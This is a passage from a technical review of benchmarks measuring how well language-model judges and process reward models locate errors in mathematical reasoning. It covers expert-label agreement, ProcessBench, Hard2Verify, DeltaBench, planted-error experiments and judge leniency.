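Yeadon and colleagues did separate them for their physics solutions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the solver made the mistake while exploring or repaired it later. Seven mistakes were in side remarks and seven were slips that did not change the requested result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. The 16% is not directly comparable with the 51.8% because the solvers were newer than those in ProcessBench and the labelling rule was more lenient about missing justification.

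In a pilot before the main study, the lead author labelled nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 other solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, and to within one step 64.3% of the time. These rates are not corrected for chance, and 18 solutions are too few to make them precise.

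The annotators also had to rate each solution's coherence and choose an error type. Of the 98 judgements about type, 74.5% fell into two of the categories, and 92.2% of the coherence ratings were identical. The researchers learned very little from either field and dropped both from the main study, although most of the errors may really have belonged to those two types.

Much of the discussion after the pilot was about exploratory reasoning, the largest source of disagreement, and it led to the study's rule on exploration. The 43.4% therefore comes from annotators working before the rules were final, and a later group might have agreed more often.

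The researchers produced two independent sets of labels for the main study. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models labelled all of them in a five-round debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 challenged it, Claude replied, GPT-5.5 made a separate annotation, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading everything. The physicists and the models agreed on 95.6% of final answers and on whether there was an error in 79.3% of solutions. Where both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time. Random picks would have matched 15.1% of the time, so chance-corrected agreement on the step is (0.514 − 0.151)/(1 − 0.151), or about 0.43.

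The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing the source of each label, and also consulted two newer models. The author set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that reached the right answer through a false step, so two thirds of the labels in that group depend on one person's decision. The annotators also had the reference answers, and Yeadon and colleagues note that this could make subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with right answers.

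Uncertain labels lower judges' scores. Eight judges without a reference answer named the exact step in an average of 26.1% of all 107 erroneous solutions. That average rose to 38.2% on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step. Some of the improvement probably comes from better labels and some from more obvious errors. But the judges still missed most of the agreed steps, so bad labels can't be the main reason for their low scores.

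### Labels that reviewers settle together

Pandit and colleagues labelled Hard2Verify through repeated review, whereas ProcessBench gets its labels by counting votes. They labelled three solutions by hand, went through examples with the annotators and revised the instructions. A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, then marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three rounds of review to resolve disagreements. The annotators had the official competition solutions, with a warning that other approaches could be valid, and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

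Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took 63. For 200 solutions that comes to 510 hours, which matches the researchers' total of "over 500 hours". If the 63 minutes cover all three reviews, each took about 21 minutes, which is enough to check someone else's grading but hardly enough to grade the solution from scratch.

Reviewers can correct oversights that a vote would leave in place, and a solution can be kept even if annotators first disagreed about it. But a reviewer who starts from an existing label may accept it too easily, so three reviews are weaker evidence than three independent labels. Pandit and colleagues also don't report how often reviewers changed a label, so one can't estimate a single expert's score the way one can for ProcessBench. Using language models as aids adds some risk that annotators and judges share blind spots.

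*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) examines models' predictions of what short programs would output. The researchers could run each program to find the correct output, a check that mathematicians and physicists don't have. For each wrong prediction, three authors independently labelled the program statement at which the reasoning first departed from the program's actual behaviour. Three other authors reviewed the labels, and the group resolved disagreements by consensus.

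In one trace, Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8 during the third pass through a loop and carried the mistake forward. Two annotators who disagreed about that step could settle it by printing the value. The researchers give no agreement rate, though it is probably high where a wrong value marks the error. They looked only at traces with wrong outputs, so their labels don't cover mistakes that cancelled out and left the output correct.

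### Why experts choose different steps

Part of the disagreement arises because annotators have to judge many steps. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), pairs of annotators assessed answers to questions that require combining several facts. They disagreed about the correctness of the final answer in 0.3% of responses, but about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9%. Disagreements add up over the steps, as a stepwise judge's false alarms do. If two annotators had an independent 3% chance of disagreeing on each step, they would disagree somewhere in 24% of nine-step solutions.

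Some disagreement between experts comes from oversight. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a different task, in which two experts labelled contradictions separately and then discussed the examples they had labelled differently. They ended in complete agreement on nearly all of them. In 69.3% of the changed labels, an expert had missed a contradiction at first. If mathematics experts behave similarly, discussion would save many of the solutions that ProcessBench discarded, although agreement after discussion can also mean that one expert deferred to the more confident one.

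Other disagreements are about rules, so more careful annotation won't remove them. For example, a solver may forget the negative numbers in a proof that has to cover both positive and negative ones. This mistake is an omission, so it isn't in any step. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark the last step of the proof for such omissions or, if the gap affected only an intermediate result, the step that states that result. An equally sensible rule would mark the step where the solver set up the incomplete list of cases. A judge that follows this second rule will be marked wrong on the location even if it identifies the flaw correctly.

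*LeanPRM* (2026) suggests that something similar may have happened with its verifier, which was trained to flag the first unjustified step. The ProcessBench rule is more lenient about missing justification, so the verifier should often flag an earlier step than the experts did. During training, the number of flags before the labelled step rose from 158 to 379. That fits the paper's explanation, which it does not test, but it would also fit a verifier that was becoming too prone to flag steps in general.

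A benchmark could avoid some of these penalties by accepting more than one answer. Lightman and colleagues came close to this when they checked their labellers. They marked which steps in the test questions could reasonably be labelled incorrect. Labellers had to complete 30 of these questions before the second phase of the project, and the researchers later removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

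### Whether agreement between experts sets a ceiling for judges

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the best result a model could achieve. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a study of changes in policy documents, two human coders had a kappa of 0.527 and the best classifier reached 0.524. The researchers describe this as 99% of the ceiling and attribute the remaining errors to ambiguous labels.

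A judge can, however, agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each physics solution has one true first faulty step, each annotator independently finds it 66% of the time, and no two annotators pick the same wrong step. Two annotators would then agree on 0.66² ≈ 44% of solutions, close to the rate in the pilot. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 66% of the time, and with a majority label more often. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in a large set of simulations, especially when the annotators were noisy.

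A model can also agree with people more than they agree with each other when the labels are real. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and a language model labelled errors in the records of AI agents. The two people had a kappa of 0.472 with each other, while the model's average kappa with them was 0.538. The confidence intervals overlap, so the model's agreement was not clearly higher, but the agreement between the two people evidently didn't limit it.

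On ProcessBench, it is fairer to compare judges with the estimated 85% for a single expert, because judges are scored against the panel's label, not one person's. A judge could exceed this figure too, by making fewer mistakes than an individual expert. To score 100%, it would also have to reproduce the panel's mistakes.

Under one condition, a score against expert labels is actually a lower limit on a judge's true accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) contains the proof. Write a for the expert label, b for the judge's label and t for the true one. The condition is that, when the experts are wrong, the judge is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one:

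P(b = t | a ≠ t) > P(b = x | a ≠ t) for every wrong label x

Then P(a = b) ≤ P(b = t). The judge loses more credit when it is right and the experts are wrong than it gains when it makes the same mistakes they do.

In an invented example, the experts are right on 90% of solutions, and the judge agrees with them on nine tenths of those, or 81% of the total. On the other 10%, the judge finds the true step half the time and repeats the experts' mistake a tenth of the time. Its score, measured as agreement with the experts, is 81 + 1 = 82%, but its true accuracy is 81 + 5 = 86%. If the judge instead repeated the experts' mistake half the time and found the true step a tenth of the time, its score would be 86%, overstating its true accuracy of 82%.

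Experts and judges may well make the same mistakes. Both may rely on the same reference solution, and references can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues rejected 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely as incorrect or unphysical. Experts and judges may also share a reason for missing a subtle error.

Expert labels are therefore good evidence of whether a solution contains an error, and they can separate judges whose scores on the same solutions are far apart. They are much weaker evidence that a judge is wrong when it names a different step, especially on hard problems. For judges that already score about as well as a single expert, it would be useful to have experts reread the solutions where the judge and the label differ, without being told which step the judge chose.

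## Tests of judges on errors that models made themselves

Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in late 2024 and measured judges' balanced F1 for naming the first faulty step. Scores ranged from near zero to roughly the level of a single expert.

| Judge or PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
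| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

The top two, o1-mini and QwQ, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The open process reward models did acceptably on grade-school problems and badly on olympiad ones.

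Small open models have since caught up with GPT-4o. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.9 for Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning switched off, and 69.9 with a prompt that told it to be more critical. PRMs improved too, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 78.3. When Gan and colleagues compared PRMs in 2026, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall score, which they attributed to its large number of step labels.

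The easier half of ProcessBench, the GSM8K and MATH problems, probably can't distinguish between strong judges any more. Claude Opus 5.5's 85% exact accuracy in Theron's test came only from these problems, and o1-mini had already located about 86% of the errors in them in 2024. Both figures are close to the estimated 89% or so for a single expert, so some of the remaining misses may be disagreements about the correct label.

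Contamination may also inflate scores, because a judge that has memorized the answer to a problem is in effect working with a reference answer. The problems come from public test sets, and the labelled solutions are also public. Zheng and colleagues removed every ProcessBench problem from the training data of their own PRM, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that for GPT-4o or o1-mini.

### Detecting an error and naming the first one

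For Hard2Verify, a harder test, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from ten olympiads held in 2024 or later. Of the 200 solutions they kept, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, against about 10% in ProcessBench, so remembering a final answer helps a judge less. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

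GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 85.8 for judging individual steps, 89.5 for deciding whether a whole solution was correct, and 69.7 for identifying the first error. The lower first-error score was partly due to the prompt, since it rose to 75.7 when GPT-5 had to give a verdict on every step.

The published averages also reveal how often each judge detected an error without locating it. If M is balanced accuracy and H is balanced F1, the two underlying accuracies are

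M ± √(M(M − H))

For GPT-5's verdicts on whole solutions, M is 89.69 and H is 89.52, which gives 93.6% and 85.8%. For the first error, using the same step verdicts, M is 76.72 and H is 75.66, which gives 85.7% and 67.7%. Accuracy on correct solutions must be the same in both cases, because the judge has to pass every step either way. It is therefore the shared value, about 86%. The same calculation works for other judges:

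| Judge | Correct solutions passed | Erroneous solutions with any step flagged | Erroneous solutions with the first faulty step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 58% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 16% | 4% |

GPT-5 detected almost every erroneous solution, but in about a quarter of them the first step it flagged was the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected more errors than gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but did not locate more of them.

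Detection is easier partly because Hard2Verify also counts propagated errors as wrong, so an erroneous solution has about five wrong steps. A judge that misses the first can still get credit for detection by flagging a later one. It can also get credit by flagging a correct step, since any flag marks the solution as erroneous.

The percentages in the first column are imprecise. They are consistent with a total of only 42 fully correct solutions, in which case each solution changes a judge's score by 2.4 points.

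PRMs did much worse here than on ProcessBench. At identifying the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Skywork-PRM-7B's from 42.1 to 8.4. Pandit and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the fact that some PRMs predict success at reaching a short answer, which is of little use for a proof. But the two benchmarks also differ in their problems, solvers and standard of justification, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

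### Why weak judges miss errors

The weaker judges in the table pass nearly all solutions, correct or not. Llama-3.3-70B, which had averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench, flagged only about one in six erroneous solutions.

Many of the accepted steps look like reasonable mathematics. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input and then wrote that it held in general. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases but considered only odd values of an integer m. The judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. To reject them, it would have had to detect that the first lacked a general proof and the second omitted even values of m.

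Weak judges also accept simple arithmetic errors. Zhou and colleagues give an example from ProcessBench in which the solver simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B described the step in words and approved it without redoing the calculation. They found that in such cases the judge's written check mostly repeated the solver's working.

They suspected that the model was inclined towards a verdict before it wrote the check, and tested this on its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They collected solutions that Qwen3-8B had judged correctly on some attempts and wrongly accepted on others. They then took the average difference between the hidden states just before the correct checks and those just before the wrong ones, and used it as a direction for strictness. Adding this direction to the hidden states at paragraph breaks cut false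 acceptances on MATH problems by up to 33%, and the judge wrote out the error and the corrected result. A similar direction for leniency cut false rejections by up to 57%.

Leniency is only part of the problem, though. On Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning switched on located 12.8% of first errors and passed 94.0% of correct solutions. A more critical prompt changed these figures to 18.0% and 78.6%, and adding a selective version of the steering method changed them to 21.5% and 76.2%. With both changes, the judge objected much more often but still failed to name the right step in nearly four fifths of the erroneous solutions.

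In Pandit and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 on steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest.

Weak judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B passed only 2.7% of correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 98.3% but located only 3.4% of the errors. Their balanced F1 scores, 5.1 and 6.5, are almost the same. Anyone who plans to use a small judge needs its separate accuracies on correct and faulty solutions to know which way it fails.

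### Newer judges on Hard2Verify

The results for 2026 models mostly concern judging steps, not naming the first error. Wang and colleagues report these balanced F1 scores for single judges:

| Judge | Balanced F1 on steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 69.4 |

GPT-5.4's lead is well outside the margins of error, which are about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3 to 7 points for the others. The order of the other four is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 81.7% of the steps it flagged but found only 62.5% of the wrong ones, so even a strong judge can miss wrong steps more often than it flags correct ones.

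These scores do not show that judges have become worse since 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 and GPT-5 scored 85.8. Wang and colleagues used their own defect-listing prompt, which lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 1.4 points but may have lowered other judges' scores more. gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 in the earlier study and no more than about 69 in the later one.

Still, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 with the same prompt. Either judging did not improve between those two models, or both are near the highest score the labels allow.

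### Long reasoning traces

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on the long, exploratory traces that reasoning models write before they answer, rather than on tidy, exam-style proofs like those in Hard2Verify. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, with an average length of 4,418 tokens. They cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per trace, and people with master's degrees or doctorates labelled each section.

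In DeltaBench, a judge has to list every faulty section, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can name the first. The score is ordinary F1, calculated for each trace and then averaged. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, at 40.8. It found 57% of the faulty sections, and 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Although o1-mini had far outperformed every other judge on ProcessBench, it scored 19.9 here.

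In 2026, Wang et al. measured 43.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all the same traces, using the same kind of score, a surprisingly small gain over GPT-4-turbo. Its balanced F1 was 58.4, about 15 points below its score on Hard2Verify. GPT-5.4 did slightly better. Long traces are evidently hard to judge, but their labels may also be harder to reproduce. He et al. found that about 27% of sections were redundant and about 68% of the solvers' self-checks were useless, and annotators had to decide which of these passages contained errors.

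He et al. also found that judges' scores were markedly lower on traces of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000–3,000. The performance of PRMs, which score one section after another, varied less with length but was worse overall. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because harder problems tend to produce longer traces and their errors may be subtler. To isolate it, one would have to add correct but unnecessary steps to the same solution and see whether the judge still found the error.

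ProcessBench has the same limitation, since its olympiad solutions are longer than its grade-school ones. Its results do show that harder problems affect judges in different ways. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.3-70B located 68.6% of the errors in GSM8K solutions but 29.0% in the harder Omni-MATH solutions, while the share of correct solutions it passed fell only from 96.9% to 88.0%. Qwen3-8B located about 54% of the errors in both sets but raised more false alarms on Omni-MATH, where it passed 73.4% of correct solutions, compared with 96.4% on GSM8K.

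On DeltaBench, most judges were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36% on calculation and 23% on strategy.

### Solutions written by people

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges that can grade models' solutions can also grade people's. It uses 224 answers from high-school examinations, 16 for each of 14 problems, and another 224 that language models wrote in the manner of a student. Experts marked both sets in the same way. Each judge received the reference solution and the marking scheme and returned a score, so the test measures grading rather than localisation.

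| Judge | Exact score, models' answers | Exact score, students' answers | Off by 2 or more, models' answers | Off by 2 or more, students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on the students' answers than on the models'. A second human marker gave the same score as the first on 82% of 50 sampled student answers and never differed by 2 points or more, so vague marking rules can't explain the gap. The models' answers didn't contain fewer mistakes either, since the experts' labels yielded 328 erroneous passages in the models' answers and 278 in the students'.

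Mao and colleagues suggest that students' reasoning is less familiar to the judges. Students' errors were more varied than models' errors, and a language model predicted the students' next steps less well. Rewriting the style of the answers did not close the gap. Scanning the handwriting could also account for some of the gap, although the researchers corrected the scanned text and removed unusable answers.

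The judges were often too lenient here as well. Gemini 3 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by at least 2 points on 64 student answers. In 26 of these, they disagreed about how severe an error was, and Gemini 3 Pro often gave credit for work that followed from a mistake when the marking scheme gave none. In another 20, they disagreed about gaps in the logic, which Gemini 3 Pro tended to overlook.

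### Judging one's own solutions

Researchers often use the same model as solver and judge for convenience. He et al. found that DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were all worse at finding errors in their own traces than in other models' traces. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose score was 36% lower on its own traces.

One explanation is that a model repeats its own misunderstanding when it checks its work. Some solvers also make mistakes that are harder for any judge to find. Calculation errors are the easiest to recognise, and they made up only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's errors, compared with 17.9% of QwQ's. The kind of errors DeepSeek-R1 makes may therefore explain at least part of the 36%.

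Pandit and colleagues' results show why a judge's score on its own errors needs to be compared with other judges' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work isn't enough to show that it is blind to its own errors. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three judges to find.

In a hypothetical example, a judge finds 50% of its own errors and 70% of another solver's, while an unrelated judge finds 55% and 72% of the same errors. Adjusting for the difficulty of the errors, as measured by the unrelated judge's 17-point gap, reduces the first judge's gap from 20 points to 3. Without the second judge, one might wrongly attribute all 20 points to self-judging.

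There is better evidence that models accept correct steps more often when the steps are their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Part of the gap could be due to how clearly GPT-5's solutions are written.

### Whether good solvers make good judges

Better solvers are usually better judges when the models compared differ greatly in strength. Pandit and colleagues noticed that their ranking of judges roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, and they suggest a judge may need a certain level of solving ability. Zhou and colleagues cite three other studies that found a positive correlation between solving and judging ability.

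A model's skill at solving problems is too loosely related to its skill at judging solutions to be used for choosing a judge. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which was trained specially for mathematics, scored 45.5, while the general model of the same size scored 61.2. On DeltaBench, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o-mini. The judges in *RealMath-Eval* could solve high-school problems almost perfectly, but none matched the experts' scores on more than 38% of student answers.

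Pandit and colleagues also tested whether judging is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right as a solver with the share it labelled correctly when judging its own solution. The second share was almost always higher, and they take this as a hopeful sign that a judge need not be as strong as the solver.

Comparing a judge's accuracy in labelling steps with the solver's share of correct steps favours the judge. A judge that accepts every step without reading it ties with the solver on every problem. If 60% of the steps in a solution are correct, for example, it labels 60% of them correctly. Beating the solver's share therefore shows only that the judge does better than accepting everything.

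A more useful test would have the judge try to solve each problem first. Researchers would then compare how often it finds the labelled error in solutions to the problems it solved and to the problems it failed. If the difference were large, they could use a judge's own attempts to decide which of its labels to trust. The comparison would have to account for difficulty, since solutions to the problems a judge fails probably contain subtler errors.

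### Applying the scores to a new solver or subject

A judge's score is specific to the solutions it was tested on. ProcessBench contains mistakes made by Qwen and Llama models from 2024, mostly in the first few steps. Hard2Verify contains mistakes made by three models from 2025, and even among these, judges found some models' errors much more easily than others'. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that evaluators trained on older models' solutions transfer poorly to newer models' solutions. The same judge could be less accurate on a solver that makes fewer, subtler mistakes.

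The ranking of judges can also change with the subject. On DeltaBench, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama-3.1-70B by 27.0 to 21.5 in mathematics but lost by 27.5 to 39.2 in general reasoning. How judging methods compare may also depend on the benchmark. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares a new method with a simple prompt, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. The new method found every labelled error in a proof about as often as the simple prompt did on Hard2Verify, but more often on a benchmark of errors in mathematics papers.

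A judge's flags could become less trustworthy as solvers make fewer errors, even if it still flags the same shares of erroneous and correct solutions. GPT-5 flagged 94% of the erroneous solutions in Hard2Verify and 14% of the correct ones. Because nearly four fifths of the solutions are erroneous, about 96% of those it flagged contained an error. If a better solver made an error in only 100 of 1,000 solutions, GPT-5 would, at the same rates, flag 94 of these and about 129 of the 900 correct ones, so fewer than half of the flagged solutions would contain an error.

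## Experiments with errors planted in correct solutions

Expert labels for natural errors are slow to collect, and experts often disagree on hard problems. Researchers can instead plant an error in a correct solution, so they know where the error is and what kind it is. They can then show a judge the solution with and without the error. If the verdicts differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the error caused the difference.

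The drawback is that planted errors differ from the ones models make. A solver that writes 67 − 13 = 55 goes on to use 55, but when a researcher changes one 54 to 55, later steps usually still use 54. The edit may also stand out from the text around it. Both differences could make a planted error easier to find, although a judge could overlook a wrong number that no later step uses.

### The audit of CoT-Pass@k

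Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if a judge also approves its reasoning, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether the judge does this. They took 720 correct solutions that two small Qwen3.5 models had written to competition and school-examination problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four edited copies of each solution, so there was no change in writing style for a judge to notice.

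The three judges were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and R1-distill, the 8-billion-parameter model that the metric's designers had used. Each judged every copy three times, and the majority verdict counted. The table illustrates the edits using the earlier counting problem, whose correct solution has the intermediate step 50 + 33 − 16 = 67 and ends with 67 − 13 = 54.

| Edit | Counting example | V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
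|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer 54 | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle | "50 + 33 − 16 = 68", answer still 54 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter deleted | No final subtraction, answer still 54 | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final number only | "67 − 13 = 54", then answer 55 | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final number everywhere | "67 − 13 = 55", then answer 55 | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. Requiring all three verdicts to be favourable didn't help, since Qwen3.6 then accepted 81% of the edited solutions and 81% of the unedited ones. The judges' prompt included instructions to check computational accuracy step by step and listed calculation errors among the things to look for, so the prompt can't explain the result.

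The last two rows distinguish checking the steps from checking whether they agree with the final answer. Carrying the wrong answer through the solution adds false steps, so a judge that checked the steps should accept these copies no more often than copies with only a wrong final number. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted them more often, evidently because they gave credit when the reasoning agreed with the answer, even if both were wrong. R1-distill did not accept them more often, but it accepted most copies of either kind.

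The larger judges must check more than consistency, however, or they would accept consistent wrong answers about as often as correct solutions. V4-Flash rejected three quarters of the consistent wrong answers, so it must often have solved the problem itself or noticed a false step such as 67 − 13 = 55. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of consistent wrong answers within 1% of the right one, but only 26% of those more than double it.

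A judge looking for the first false step should reject "50 + 33 − 16 = 68", but one looking for an unrepaired error could reasonably treat it as a typo, because the solution continues with 67. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps relied on the edited numbers, and some edits may have been in side calculations. The judges also missed these edits in the school-examination solutions, which were much shorter than the others, so trace length doesn't fully explain the misses.

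The judges did not approve everything, either. Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of the right-answer solutions from current solvers but only 61.6% of those from the older Qwen2.5 models. It may have rejected some of the older solutions for real errors of kinds that the four edits don't imitate. For current solvers, the judge's approval adds little information. With 64 attempts per problem, their CoT-Pass@k averaged only 4.1 points below Pass@k, compared with 19.7 points for the older solvers.

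### Finding the planted step

The audit measured only whether judges accepted a solution. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, also asked them to locate the error. They chose 450 solutions from PRM800K, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. People had marked every step in these solutions as correct and useful. A language model then rewrote one step in each solution so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed from the step before. The rewritten step was never in the first 30% or the last 10% of the solution.

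Mittal and Arike gave the judges two tasks. In the first, the judges received the solution up to a given step and assessed whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the second, they received the whole solution and identified the first faulty step, if there was one. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original, correct solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Given step: planted errors caught | Given step: false alarms | Whole solution: any step flagged | Whole solution: planted step named | Correct solutions flagged |
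|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

All three judges flagged many of the edited solutions without correctly locating the error. They also flagged about half of the correct solutions, so some of their flags on edited solutions must have been false alarms too. Combining the last two columns gives a balanced F1 of about 51% for GPT-4.1, 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 64% for o4-mini. When the judges chose the wrong step, it tended to be too early, so they may have stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

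The typical solution had 13 steps. If o4-mini's false alarms were independent from step to step, it would flag about 76% of correct solutions when checking one step at a time, compared with the 40% it flagged when reading the whole solution.

Detection also depended on how the edit was worded. When asked about the given step, o4-mini caught 93–95% of edits that swapped a number or an operator but 81% of moderate rewrites, though there were only 37 of those. The steps it wrongly accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols. A judge can check an equation by calculating, but it may have to assess a sentence about why a method applies by how plausible it sounds.

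Mittal and Arike also deleted steps instead of changing them, and asked judges to rate the solution's completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see which steps were missing. Because GPT-4.1 is also one of the judges under test, the comparison is better evidence that judges overrate incomplete solutions than of how much they overrate them.

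### Planting different kinds of error

*PRMBench* (Song, Su et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to edit PRM800K solutions to create eight kinds of fault. A ninth class contains correct alternative solutions. Judges and PRMs assess every step, and the score combines an F1 for correct steps with one for faulty steps. Random guessing scores 50.

| Planted fault | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | People |
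|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 57.0 | 65.6 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 62.4 | 63.7 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| False statement | 72.0 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 69.7 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 70.7 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| False statement made confidently | 71.1 | 72.3 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Missing condition | 62.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
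| Subtly altered statement | 65.7 | 64.8 | 71.2 | 82.1 |

Redundancy and circularity need not make any step false, so the PRM's near-chance score on redundant steps is unsurprising. Among the other faults, missing conditions were the hardest for all three models.

The type labels record the error GPT-4o was told to insert, which may differ from the one it inserted. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged slightly more than 92% of the edits correct and reasonable, so several hundred of the 6,216 items may be defective. The classes also overlap, since a misapplied rule and a confident falsehood are both false statements. A low score for one class might reflect how GPT-4o carried out that instruction rather than how hard the error type is in general.

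### Telling the judge what to look for

If judges miss omissions because they aren't looking for them, a different prompt should help. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes. They removed a necessary premise, added a contradiction or invented a detail, and compared three prompts for the judge. The prompt made little difference for contradictions and invented details but a great deal for omissions:

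| Prompt | Omissions detected | Clean explanations flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 55.5% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% | 79.5% |
| Question about omissions only | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Listing the error types in the prompt more than doubled detection without adding false alarms. When asked only about omissions, the judge caught a few more but also reported omissions in half of the clean explanations. In studies of error types, a prompt that emphasises one type could therefore inflate that type's share of the results.

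Listing an error type in the prompt does not guarantee that the judge will catch it. The CoT-Pass@k prompt lists omission and incompleteness, yet deleting the last quarter of a solution lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. Those solutions were long mathematical traces, and the remaining text may have contained most of the argument. Moral explanations are shorter, but which premises they need is more debatable.

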